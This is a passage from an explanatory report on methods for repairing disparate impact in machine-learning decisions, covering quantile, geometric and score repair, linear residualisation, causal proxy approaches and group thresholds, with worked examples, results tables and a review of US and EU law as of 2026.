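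In the earlier example of a college that admits everyone who scores above 550, random repair with λ = 0.5 would admit 33% of women and 8% of men, a ratio of 0.24. Geometric repair with the same λ gave a ratio of 0.11. But random repair can treat people with the same record differently by chance. Of two men who both scored 500, one could get the repaired score of 625 and be admitted, while the other kept his 500 and was rejected.

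On the Adult data, del Barrio and colleagues looked for the smallest λ that brought the disparate impact ratio to 0.8, allowing for sampling error.

| Model | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.8% |

Random repair had the lower error in both cases, but its advantage in fairness was less consistent. For the random forest, both methods needed the same λ, and geometric repair gave the higher ratio at higher values of λ.

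### Removing only the linear correlation

Linear residualisation is much simpler. It uses regression to predict each feature from S and keeps only the part that the regression cannot explain. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, includes it as a tool called CorrelationRemover. For a feature *z* and a single protected attribute *s* with mean s̄, the repaired value is

z* = z − w(s − s̄),

where *w* is the slope that minimises the squared error when predicting *z* from *s*. If S has two values, *w* is the difference between the group means, and the repair shifts each group up or down until the means are equal. A setting called alpha allows partial repair, as λ does in geometric repair.

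The method works with any number of protected attributes, including continuous ones such as age, and needs far less data than estimating whole distributions. He and colleagues repaired 103 features of the Adult data in under 200 milliseconds, and the repaired features had an average correlation of more than 0.99 with the originals. They also proved that a linear regression trained on fully repaired features makes predictions that are uncorrelated with S. Its coefficients are the same as in a regression that includes S as an extra variable.

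When S has two values, zero correlation between S and the prediction means only that both groups have the same average prediction. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other. Residualisation changes nothing because the means match. A cut-off at 2 then selects 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, a disparate impact ratio of 0.14. Quantile repair would remove this difference.

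Residualisation also leaves the employer's data unchanged. If the employer adds the two columns to get a points score, group A scores 0 or 2 and group B always scores 1. The averages are equal, so the score is uncorrelated with the group. But if the employer hires everyone with 2 points, it still hires half of group A and nobody from group B.

Fairlearn's documentation warns that a lack of correlation does not imply independence, and recommends the tool mainly for linear and generalised linear models. He and colleagues' results support this advice. After fully repairing the Adult data with age as S, they tried to guess people's age group from each model's income predictions. Always guessing the larger group would be right 67% of the time. Guesses based on logistic regression's predictions did no better, but those based on a support vector machine's were right 73% of the time, and those based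 on a random forest's 72%.

Residualisation can even add information about S. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages of 12.3 and 12.7 years of schooling, recorded in whole years. The repair adds 0.2 to each value in the first group and subtracts 0.2 from each value in the second. Values in the first group now end in .2 and those in the second end in .8, so a decision tree can use the decimals to identify the group exactly, which it could not do before the repair.

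Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed this effect in medical and other data, where researchers use the same regression to remove the influence of unwanted variables. As an extreme test, they removed the influence of the outcome they wanted to predict from the features. In a bank's marketing data, a decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the features should have become less informative. They then shuffled every feature, which destroyed any real connection with the outcome. The AUC was 0.48 without the removal step and 0.99 with it, so the step must have put information about the outcome into the features.

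Across ten benchmark data sets, removing the outcome from the features improved random forests on seven and decision trees on eight, while logistic regression got worse, as expected. Removing weaker, simulated variables gave signs of leakage on five of the ten. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports the same kind of effect with real variables, with models predicting two test scores slightly better after the researchers removed sex, age and education. These studies did not measure fairness, but a lender who combines residualisation with a decision tree would run the same risk.

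### Repairing the score

Even a perfect joint repair of the features guarantees only equal approval rates. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) constructed an example in which equalising the features makes the error rates more unequal. A classifier approves everyone who has a certain feature, which makes a good outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The false positive rate is 21% in the first group and 46% in the second. Giving the second group the first group's distribution of features raises its false positive rate to 65%, because more of its members then have the misleading feature. Wang and colleagues' method instead searches for changes to the disadvantaged group's features that reduce whichever gap the user chooses, and it requires a data set with true outcomes.

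*Geometric Repair for Fair Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) addressed error rates by repairing the model's score, as in the simpler version that CDEI described. This avoids the problem of joint distributions. It also needs less data, because estimates of a barycentre become much less reliable as the number of features grows. But the guarantee covers only decisions based on that one score, so a data owner cannot use it to protect a data set that other people will use to train their own models.

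A lender may change its threshold after the repair, so Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues measured the gap between groups at every threshold. They call their goal distributional parity. For a score *f* and a chosen rate γ, which can be the approval rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate, the disparity is

U<sub>γ</sub>(*f*) = average over thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of |γ<sub>a</sub>(τ) − γ<sub>b</sub>(τ)|,

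where *a* and *b* are the two groups. Distributional parity holds when this average is zero. For approval rates, the average equals the earth-mover distance between the groups' score distributions, so a full repair of the scores reduces it to zero.

Full repair can overshoot when the goal is equal true positive rates. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in one group are qualified and 30 out of 100 in the other, and the scores rank everyone perfectly. After a full repair, a threshold that approves 24 people from the first group also approves 24 from the second, so the true positive rates are 60% and 80%. A partial repair may come closer to equality. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the disparity is a convex function of λ. Any local minimum is therefore the global minimum, so a simple search can find the best λ.

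The procedure first estimates each group's score distribution and calculates the fully repaired scores, which requires group labels but no outcomes. It then tests different values of λ on data with known outcomes and keeps the one with the smallest disparity. Like quantile repair, it requires each new applicant's group label.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the procedure on the Adult data, with sex as S, and on newer US census data, with race as S and the same income threshold. They compared it with Feldman and colleagues' feature repair and with an earlier method that fully equalises the score distributions. The gaps below are average differences in true positive rates across thresholds.

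| Method | Race: gap | Race: AUC | Sex: gap | Sex: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.219 | 0.834 | 0.065 | 0.884 |
| Feature repair | 0.042 | 0.810 | 0.014 | 0.769 |
| Full score repair | 0.028 | 0.800 | 0.052 | 0.878 |
| Partial score repair | 0.025 | 0.816 | 0.014 | 0.882 |

On the race data, the best λ was about 0.73. All three repairs greatly reduced the average gap, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation between runs. But partial score repair had the smallest gap at the worst threshold, 0.068, down from 0.430 before repair. On the sex data, it matched the fairness of feature repair and lost much less accuracy.

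The results for equalized odds are harder to interpret because the paper adds the false negative and false positive rates together, so a group with more errors of one kind and fewer of the other can appear to be treated equally. On the sex data, the repair reduced even this measure only slightly, from 0.035 to 0.032.

The method guarantees zero disparity only for approval rates, and only with a full repair. For the other rates, it finds the best available λ, which may leave a gap. *A Tale of Two Measures*, an earlier version of the work by Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues, proved that the repair keeps the order of people within each group, as repairing features does. The repaired scores therefore keep any mistakes in that order that the original model learned from biased labels.

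## Repairing only the illegitimate use of a proxy, from 2017

A full repair removes every association between the features and S, whatever its cause. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a college with two departments. Chemistry admits 60% of its applicants and English admits 20%, and neither favours men or women. If 80% of the men apply to Chemistry and 80% of the women to English, the college admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women. The disparate impact ratio is 0.54, far below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8.

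Adler and colleagues' repair for categories could equalise the rates by changing the department column. It would relabel three in eight of the men who chose Chemistry as English applicants, and three in eight of the women who chose English as Chemistry applicants. The college would then admit 40% of each sex, but it would assess many people for a department they had not chosen.

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of male and 34.6% of female applicants in 1973. Women had tended to apply to departments with low admission rates, and within departments the figures slightly favoured women. If choice of department is a fair reason for unequal rates, a repair should keep the association between sex and admission that arises from that choice and remove only the others.

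### Cancelling the effect of a proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. The user chooses some of the variables that S affects and labels them proxies. These are observable facts, such as a person's name or the languages they speak at home, that correlate with S and should not influence the prediction. The method works with proxies because it is easy to imagine changing someone's name or address, but hard to say what changing their race would involve.

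A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values *p* and *p*′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = *p*)) = P(R | do(P = *p*′)).

The expression do(P = *p*) means setting the proxy to *p* for everyone, rather than selecting the people who already have that value. Residents of North and South in the invented city differ in many ways, but moving everyone to North would change only their postcode and whatever the postcode affects.

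Suppose a lender there scores applicants on postcode and savings, and savings in thousands of dollars follow the equation

savings = 10 × White + 5 × North + individual variation,

where White and North are 1 for people in those categories and 0 for everyone else. Living in North therefore adds $5,000, and White residents have $10,000 more for other reasons. The score is *a* × North + *b* × savings. Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure sets the postcode by intervention, which cuts the link from race to postcode, and then substitutes the savings equation into the score:

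score = (*a* + 5*b*) × North + 10*b* × White + *b* × individual variation.

The score does not depend on the postcode if *a* = −5*b*, which gives

score = *b* × (savings − 5 × North).

Training then determines *b*. The model needs the postcode to subtract its effect on savings. That effect would remain if the postcode were deleted.

The lender has to subtract the causal effect of postcode on savings. Average savings are 13 in North and 2 in South, so an ordinary regression of savings on postcode gives a difference of 11. That difference includes part of the effect of race. If the lender subtracted 11, moving a person from South to North would lower their score by 6*b*. This use of regression is linear residualisation with the proxy in place of S, and Kilbertus and colleagues warn against it.

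Even after the correct adjustment, average savings differ by 10 between White and Black residents, compared with 13 before it. This adjustment follows what the paper calls the benevolent viewpoint, under which any influence of S is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Under the paper's sceptical viewpoint, S may influence the prediction only through a "resolving variable", such as choice of department. The model generally needs S itself as an input to remove only the unresolved influence.

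Kilbertus and colleagues reported no experiments. Their procedure requires a correct causal graph, which cannot always be determined from data alone. They illustrate this with two graphs from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro that can produce identical data, even though the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) likewise notes that both criteria depend on a correct graph.

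Salimi and colleagues also found the definition too weak. In their example, one department admits only qualified men and another only qualified women. Half of each sex applies to each department, and half of all applicants are qualified. The college therefore admits a quarter of each sex, and setting everyone's sex to male or to female would not change the overall rate. This satisfies the definition with sex itself as the proxy, although each department excludes one sex entirely. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a stricter variant, which compares people whose other features are the same and would detect this exclusion.

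### Finding a proxy inside a model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, examined the finished model instead of using a causal graph. They defined a model as having "proxy use" of S if some part of its calculation is strongly associated with S and also influences the final decision.

They measure the association between S and the result X of that part by

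association = 1 − [H(X | S) + H(S | X)] / H(X, S).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known, and H(X, S) is the uncertainty about X and S together. The association is 0 if X and S are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The association has to hold in both directions because a postcode may reveal race even when a bank uses it harmlessly, such as to identify suburbs whose residents are as mixed as the rest of the city. Quantile repair and its successors would change the postcode whether or not its use was harmless.

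The method measures influence by replacing the part's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, and calculating how often the decision changes. The user sets a threshold ε for association and a threshold δ for influence.

This can expose a proxy that can't be detected from the decisions alone. Suppose a bank offers loans only to keen borrowers in White postcodes and only to people with little interest in borrowing in Black postcodes. If half the people in each area are keen, the offer rates are equal, so the disparate impact ratio is 1. But the model still contains a test for White postcodes that affects who gets an offer.

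The detection algorithm goes through the expressions in a model, such as the branches of a decision tree, and lists those above both thresholds. It needs the model's code and a data set that records S. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable. In the companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a model of students' grades used short study time as a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered this use acceptable because study time is relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for contraceptive advertising that used education level as a proxy for religion.

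If the person rejects a use, the algorithm tries replacing the expression, or one close to it in the model, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring association or influence below its threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least. It repeats this, without retraining the model, until no rejected use remains.

The companion paper applied this to the Adult data, with marital status as the protected attribute. A decision tree trained without marital status relied on a column called relationship, which contained nearly the same information. When the researchers removed that column too and retrained, the new tree contained a weaker proxy based on three other columns. It picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. The proxy's association and influence were both about 0.1. Deleting all three columns might have damaged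 the model, so Datta and colleagues used their repair, which removed the violation and left most of the tree unchanged.

They also inserted an artificial perfect proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted students' grades. The algorithm found it every time. Disagreement between the repaired tree and the original rose roughly linearly with the proxy's influence. This measures how much the repair changed the model's decisions, not how many of them were correct.

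A repaired model can still contain the proxy. When the researchers used sex as S in the Adult data, the first test in the tree used the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The algorithm kept that test and replaced a later test on education with a constant, which was enough to bring the relationship test's influence below the threshold.

The method can also miss proxies because it considers single expressions. Many weak proxies in different parts of a model can together predict S well, as the browsing-history example showed, and have a large combined influence without any of them reaching the threshold. For linear models, the algorithm does consider sums of terms, but the number of possible sums grows exponentially with the number of features.

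Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet their four basic requirements. Their definition therefore depends on the program's code, and two programs that make identical decisions can get different results. A company could hide a proxy by rewriting its code, so the method suits organisations that cooperate with the audit.

### Declaring some attributes legitimate

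Salimi and colleagues ask the user for a list of admissible attributes, through which S may legitimately affect the outcome. All the others are inadmissible. A classifier is "justifiably fair" if changing S by intervention never changes the distribution of its decisions O once the admissible attributes are fixed:

P(O | do(S = 0), do(K = *k*)) = P(O | do(S = 1), do(K = *k*)),

where K contains all the admissible attributes and any selection of the others. The user does not have to supply a causal graph. Salimi and colleagues proved that a classifier which predicts the labels well will meet the condition if, in its training data, the labels are independent of S and the inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible ones.

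In the college example, suppose both departments also give points for belonging to certain clubs, which have more male than female members. Chemistry now admits 65% of men and 40% of women, and English admits 30% of men and 17.5% of women. Each department has the same number of places as before. If department is admissible and club membership is not, a conditional repair removes the differences between men and women within each department and keeps the difference between departments.

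| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Conditional repair | 52% | 28% | 0.54 |
| Full repair, including department | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

Their system, Capuchin, adds and deletes training records until the required independence holds. In Chemistry's past records, 520 men were admitted and 280 refused, and 80 women were admitted and 120 refused. One possible repair deletes 40 admitted men and 40 refused women, then adds 40 refused men and 40 admitted women, which makes the admission rate in the records 60% for both sexes. Unlike Feldman and colleagues' repair, this one changes how the labels relate to the features. Finding the smallest set of changes is computationally intractable in general, so Capuchin uses approximate methods.

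On the Adult data, with sex as S, Salimi and colleagues treated education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible. They treated marital status as inadmissible, partly because the income column records household income for married people and more of the men in the data are married. They compared men's and women's odds of a high-income prediction among people with the same admissible attributes. One version of their repair, Capuchin, removed almost half of this disparity and lowered accuracy by only 1%. Training on the admissible attributes alone reduced bias by a similar amount but was much less accurate. Salimi and colleagues attribute Capuchin's higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately, so some of that accuracy came from leaving the repair incomplete.

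Other researchers repair the features instead. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* and its successor, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, use optimal transport to make the repaired features X′ independent of S among people who share an unprotected attribute U:

P(X′ | U = *u*, S = 0) = P(X′ | U = *u*, S = 1) for every value *u*.

The later paper follows work published in 2013 in distinguishing illegal discrimination, which is based on S, from "explainable" differences, which come from some other influential attribute. In its test on the Adult data, S is sex and U is whether a person's education went beyond high school. By the paper's figures, 56% of the women and 54% of the men had education beyond high school, so accepting differences due to education had little effect in that test.

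A conditional standard can also be stricter than demographic parity. In another of Salimi and colleagues' examples, one department of a college admits 80% of men and 20% of women, and the other does the reverse. Because most applicants of each sex apply to the department that disfavours them, the college admits 32% of both and satisfies demographic parity, even though both departments discriminate.

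### Disputes over what counts as legitimate

Researchers do not agree on which attributes are legitimate. Johndrow and Lum, who distrusted arrest records, repaired age and all the counts of earlier offences in the Broward County data. Salimi and colleagues used data from the same county and declared age and prior convictions admissible. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, treating prior convictions as admissible allows that difference to affect the predictions.

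Researchers also disagree about what proxy discrimination is. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found that the term has no single clear definition and that existing definitions depend variously on statistical association, causal effect and intention. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term for proxies that are predictive because of their association with a protected characteristic. The postcode in the invented city qualifies, since it predicts repayment only through race. A feature that predicted repayment for reasons other than race would not, even if it led to the same approval rates. To apply this definition, a lender has to know why a feature is predictive, which the lender can't tell from its accuracy alone.

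Even if everyone agrees on U, comparing people within its categories can mislead. Salimi and colleagues describe a college with two departments that admit every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half of each sex is qualified. One department admits all its male applicants and 80% of its female applicants, and the other admits 44% of men and 20% of women. Women have lower admission rates in both departments only because qualified men and qualified women chose differently between the departments. A repair that made qualifications independent of sex within each department would correct for a bias that did not exist.

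Defenders of selective repair can reply that people who choose full repair make the same judgment without stating it. Salimi and colleagues' framework is strictest when the list of admissible attributes is empty. Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptical criterion becomes a causal version of demographic parity if the user names no resolving variables. Someone who repairs every column has therefore decided that nothing, including an applicant's own choice of department, can justify a difference between groups.

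This reply is partly convincing, and a written list of admissible attributes gives outsiders something to challenge. But the organisation that writes the list may benefit from a permissive one, since a lender can keep a profitable proxy by declaring it admissible. The right list also depends on facts that may not be in the data. If Chemistry had discouraged women from applying, the choice of department would reflect discrimination, and a conditional repair would preserve that discrimination's effect on admissions.

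## Does repair discriminate, and does it select the right people?

In the test-score example, a woman and a man both scored 500, and quantile repair put them 187.5 points apart because of their sex. Even someone who thinks the original gap between the groups was unfair may object to that. A repair can also select the wrong people, because it can equalise approval rates and still reject qualified people in one group while accepting unqualified people in the other.

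### Scoring people relative to their own group

A single cut-off on repaired scores amounts to a separate cut-off for each group on the original scores. If the college admits everyone with a repaired score above 550, it admits women who scored above 650 and men who scored above 450. Before the repair, the college would have admitted a woman with a 600, but her repaired score is 512.5, so it now rejects her.

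US law bans this for employment tests. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported results on a general aptitude test as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, a practice known as race-norming. Congress ended it with section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The section has no exception for employers who want to avoid a disparate impact. It does not apply to lenders or college admissions, and it is less clear whether it covers inputs to a hiring model that are not test results, such as years of experience.

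*Ricci v. DeStefano* concerned a blunter remedy, which was to discard the test results altogether. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion and in what order. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results because of the racial gap was disparate treatment. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and it had none. The Court also reasoned from section 106 that an employer who may not rescore a test by race may not take the larger step of discarding it on racial grounds.

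In an appendix, Feldman and colleagues wrote that *Ricci* presents an "interesting circularity" for any repair of disparate impact, since the remedy for one group can be disparate treatment of another. They did not resolve it. Discussing a different case, they suggested that using S openly might not be ruled disparate treatment if it treated nobody unjustly, because nobody would then sue, but the woman with a 600 would have an obvious reason to sue.

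### Hiding the group from the finished model

*Ricci* left employers more freedom to design a fair test in advance than to change its results afterwards. Several methods appear to use that freedom. They rely on S only during training, for instance to limit how strongly the model's scores correlate with it, and the finished model never receives S. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, named these methods "disparate learning processes" and argued that they still treat the groups differently, though less visibly.

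If the other features *x* reveal group membership S exactly, then S = *g*(*x*) for some function *g*. Any rule *f*(*x*, S) that openly uses the group therefore makes the same decisions as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which doesn't receive S. Lipton and colleagues saw no reason for the law to treat the second rule more favorably than the first.

More often, the features reveal S only in part. The model then has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women, whose past employer had hired on work experience alone. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring. A standard method of this kind, trained on these records, raised women's hiring rate to 105% of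 men's by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men it would have rejected.

Fields of study can have the same effect as hair length, which real employers are unlikely to feed into a model. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model for computer science admissions that reaches demographic parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantages applicants in machine learning, including women. The paper warns that the incentives created by such a rule could reinforce the divisions it was meant to reduce.

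Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty reviewers had rated nearly equal shares of men and women above the bar, so the researchers planted a bias by changing a quarter of the women's positive ratings to negative. The remaining features, including country of origin and areas of interest, predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59), but the method still relied on them. It changed 43 decisions from admit to reject, and five of those applicants were women whose other features resembled those of the men.

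The alternative they recommended is to estimate each person's chance of being qualified as accurately as possible and then set a different threshold for each group. They proved that nothing else is more accurate for given selection rates. The proof is short. Selecting a person whose chance of being qualified is *p*, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

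This rises with *p*, so if each group's selection rate is fixed, the best choice is to take the people with the highest *p* in each group, which is what a separate threshold for each group does. A blind rule with the same two selection rates can at best match it.

On the admissions data, the unconstrained model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.714. The blind method could raise it to at most 0.776. At the same accuracy, group thresholds did only trivially better, reaching 0.783, but they could also bring the ratio to about 1 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public data sets.

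| Data set and protected attribute | Ratio, no constraint | Ratio, blind method | Ratio, group thresholds at the blind method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee turnover, marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer turnover, marital status | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

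These figures probably overstate the disadvantage of blindness. The blind method they tested solves its optimisation problem only approximately, and on the credit data it lowered both the ratio and the accuracy. The theorem does not depend on that method's weaknesses, but it assumes that the decision maker knows everyone's true *p*. If *p* is estimated from biased labels, or from few members of a small group, errors in the estimate lead to errors in the thresholds.

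Quantile repair is closer to group thresholds than to the blind methods, because it uses each applicant's group at decision time. With a single feature, quantile repair and group thresholds are identical. With several features, repairing each one separately can also reorder people within a group. Suppose the college adds an essay mark, equally distributed for both sexes, to the test score. One woman has 650 on the test and 10 for the essay, and another has 550 and 100, so the first leads 660 to 650. The repair changes their test scores to 550 and 475, and the second now leads 575 to 560. The repair shrinks differences in test scores by a quarter among women and enlarges them by half among men, so the essay counts for more among women than among men. Repairing the model's final score instead of the separate features avoids this.

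### Open adjustment or blindness

Accuracy is only one argument for open adjustment. Group thresholds keep the order of people within each group, and a decision maker can choose them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. Officials and the public can also see and debate a difference between two thresholds, whereas the settings of a blind method are hard to interpret. Blind methods also give developers a reason to add features that reveal S but are unrelated to the outcome, because such features make parity easier to reach.

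The case for blindness is that someone with a given record should get the same decision whatever their race or sex, and that group averages don't justify denying anyone a place. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes the constitutional version of this argument, quoting an earlier ruling that the Fourteenth Amendment "guarantees equal laws, not equal results". It adds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will start choosing people by race. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that open adjustment may itself be discrimination in some settings. Their example is Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented and also face discrimination, so a rule based only on their numbers could make their position worse.

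The Office of Legal Counsel's argument applies to the blind methods too. In its view, even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and training a model until the selection rates match has that purpose. A consistent opponent of group-aware decisions would therefore reject the blind methods and accept whatever gap the proxies produce. A supporter of equal rates has little reason to prefer the blind methods, since they are less accurate and can harm members of the group they are supposed to help. They do guarantee that two people with identical features get identical decisions, which quantile repair does not, but this guarantee does little for the experienced woman with short hair in the hiring example.

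### Equal selection rates, unequal errors

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B are qualified, and a score ranks everyone in each group perfectly. An employer with 90 places could hire all 90 qualified people, but the disparate impact ratio would be 0.5. After a full repair of the score, the employer hires the top 45 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
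| Qualified and hired | 45 | 30 |
| Qualified and rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified and hired | 0 | 15 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 55 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 21% |

The employer has turned away 15 qualified people in A and hired 15 unqualified people in B. Everyone hired from A can do the job, compared with two-thirds of those hired from B. The score has no errors, so these mistakes don't come from it.

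Hiring more or fewer people does not help. If the employer takes 15% of each group, the true positive rates are 25% in A and 50% in B. If it takes 60%, both true positive rates are 100%, but the false positive rates are 0% in A and 43% in B.

### When the record itself is biased

These error rates assume that the record of who is qualified is correct. If managers' assessments or a flawed exam produced the gap between 60 and 30, the apparent errors may be corrections. The table shows what hiring 45 people from each group would mean under three explanations of the record, all of which assume that people are ranked correctly within each group.

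| Truly qualified | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in A, 30 in B (the record is right) | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% |
| 45 in each (it favours A and penalises B) | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 60 in each (it only penalises B) | 75%, 75% | 0%, 0% |

If 45 people in each group are qualified, the repair selects exactly the right people. But an auditor who measured errors against the record would find true positive rates of 75% for A and 100% for B, and might insist on going back to 60 hires from A and 30 from B. If 60 people in each group are qualified, the repair treats the groups equally but misses a quarter of the qualified people in each.

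The repair can reduce mistakes even if bias explains only part of the gap. Suppose 50 people in A and 40 in B are qualified. Hiring 45 from each group then produces 10 mistakes, while following the record produces 20. If the total number of qualified people is 90, equal selection makes fewer mistakes than following the record when bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap, and more when it accounts for less than half.

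A model trained on repaired features is the same whichever of these explanations is true, because the training data are the same. Feldman and colleagues left the labels unchanged, so the record of 60 and 30 still marks the top 30 people in each group as qualified. In the next 30 places, it marks everyone from A as qualified and nobody from B. The repaired score does not distinguish the groups, so the model gives all 60 of these people a 50% chance of being qualified. If the record is right, the true chances are 100% for those from A and 0% for those from B. If the record only penalises B, the true chance is 100% for all of them.

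Biased labels can also give a model the wrong weights. If past managers gave people in B no credit for a certain qualification, a model trained on both groups will undervalue that qualification for everyone, and repairing the features does not correct this.

Lipton and colleagues altered their admissions labels themselves, so they knew what had changed. An employer needs evidence from outside its records to learn how far they are wrong. It could have independent assessors mark the exam again without knowing the candidates' race, or hire some people from just below the cut-off and see how they perform. Without such evidence, the employer has to assume either that most of the recorded gap is false, if it chooses demographic parity, or that the record is accurate, if it chooses equalized odds.

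### The law in December 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). That September, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact (Dorsey, 2025). In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in July (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). In April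 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 sets out how the executive branch now reads Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment. Under this reading, an employer has to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job. The person suing has to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A repaired model might be that alternative, but probably not if it is less accurate than the original, as fully repaired models often are.

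The opinion does not bind the courts. It does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. SHRM reported in December that the EEOC had withdrawn the guidelines that contain the 80% rule. That withdrawal also leaves Title VII in place, and the EEOC, quoted in National Law Review, says it does not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

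The legal risk of adjusting by group has grown. In June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). On 8 December, the agency voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that employers act unlawfully if such data motivate a decision even in part. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said the change would make discrimination harder to prove. A US employer with a biased hiring model can therefore still face a private disparate impact claim if it leaves the model alone, and a disparate treatment claim if it repairs the scores by group.

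EU law distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Lowering a woman's score because she is a woman appears to fit this definition, though EU law allows some positive action. Deman argues that the EU's AI Act does not settle such questions, because it regulates bias as a product safety issue and leaves discrimination to existing law.

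EU data protection law generally bars organisations from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not do. Providers may not pass the data on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission, with similar safeguards, to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the final wording on this point determines whether a bank that merely buys a credit model may use ethnicity data to test it. Neither the 2024 text nor the Commission's proposal clearly allows a lender to record every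 new applicant's ethnicity indefinitely, which quantile repair by ethnicity would require.

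## One cleaned representation for every task: the promise and its limits, 2013–2024

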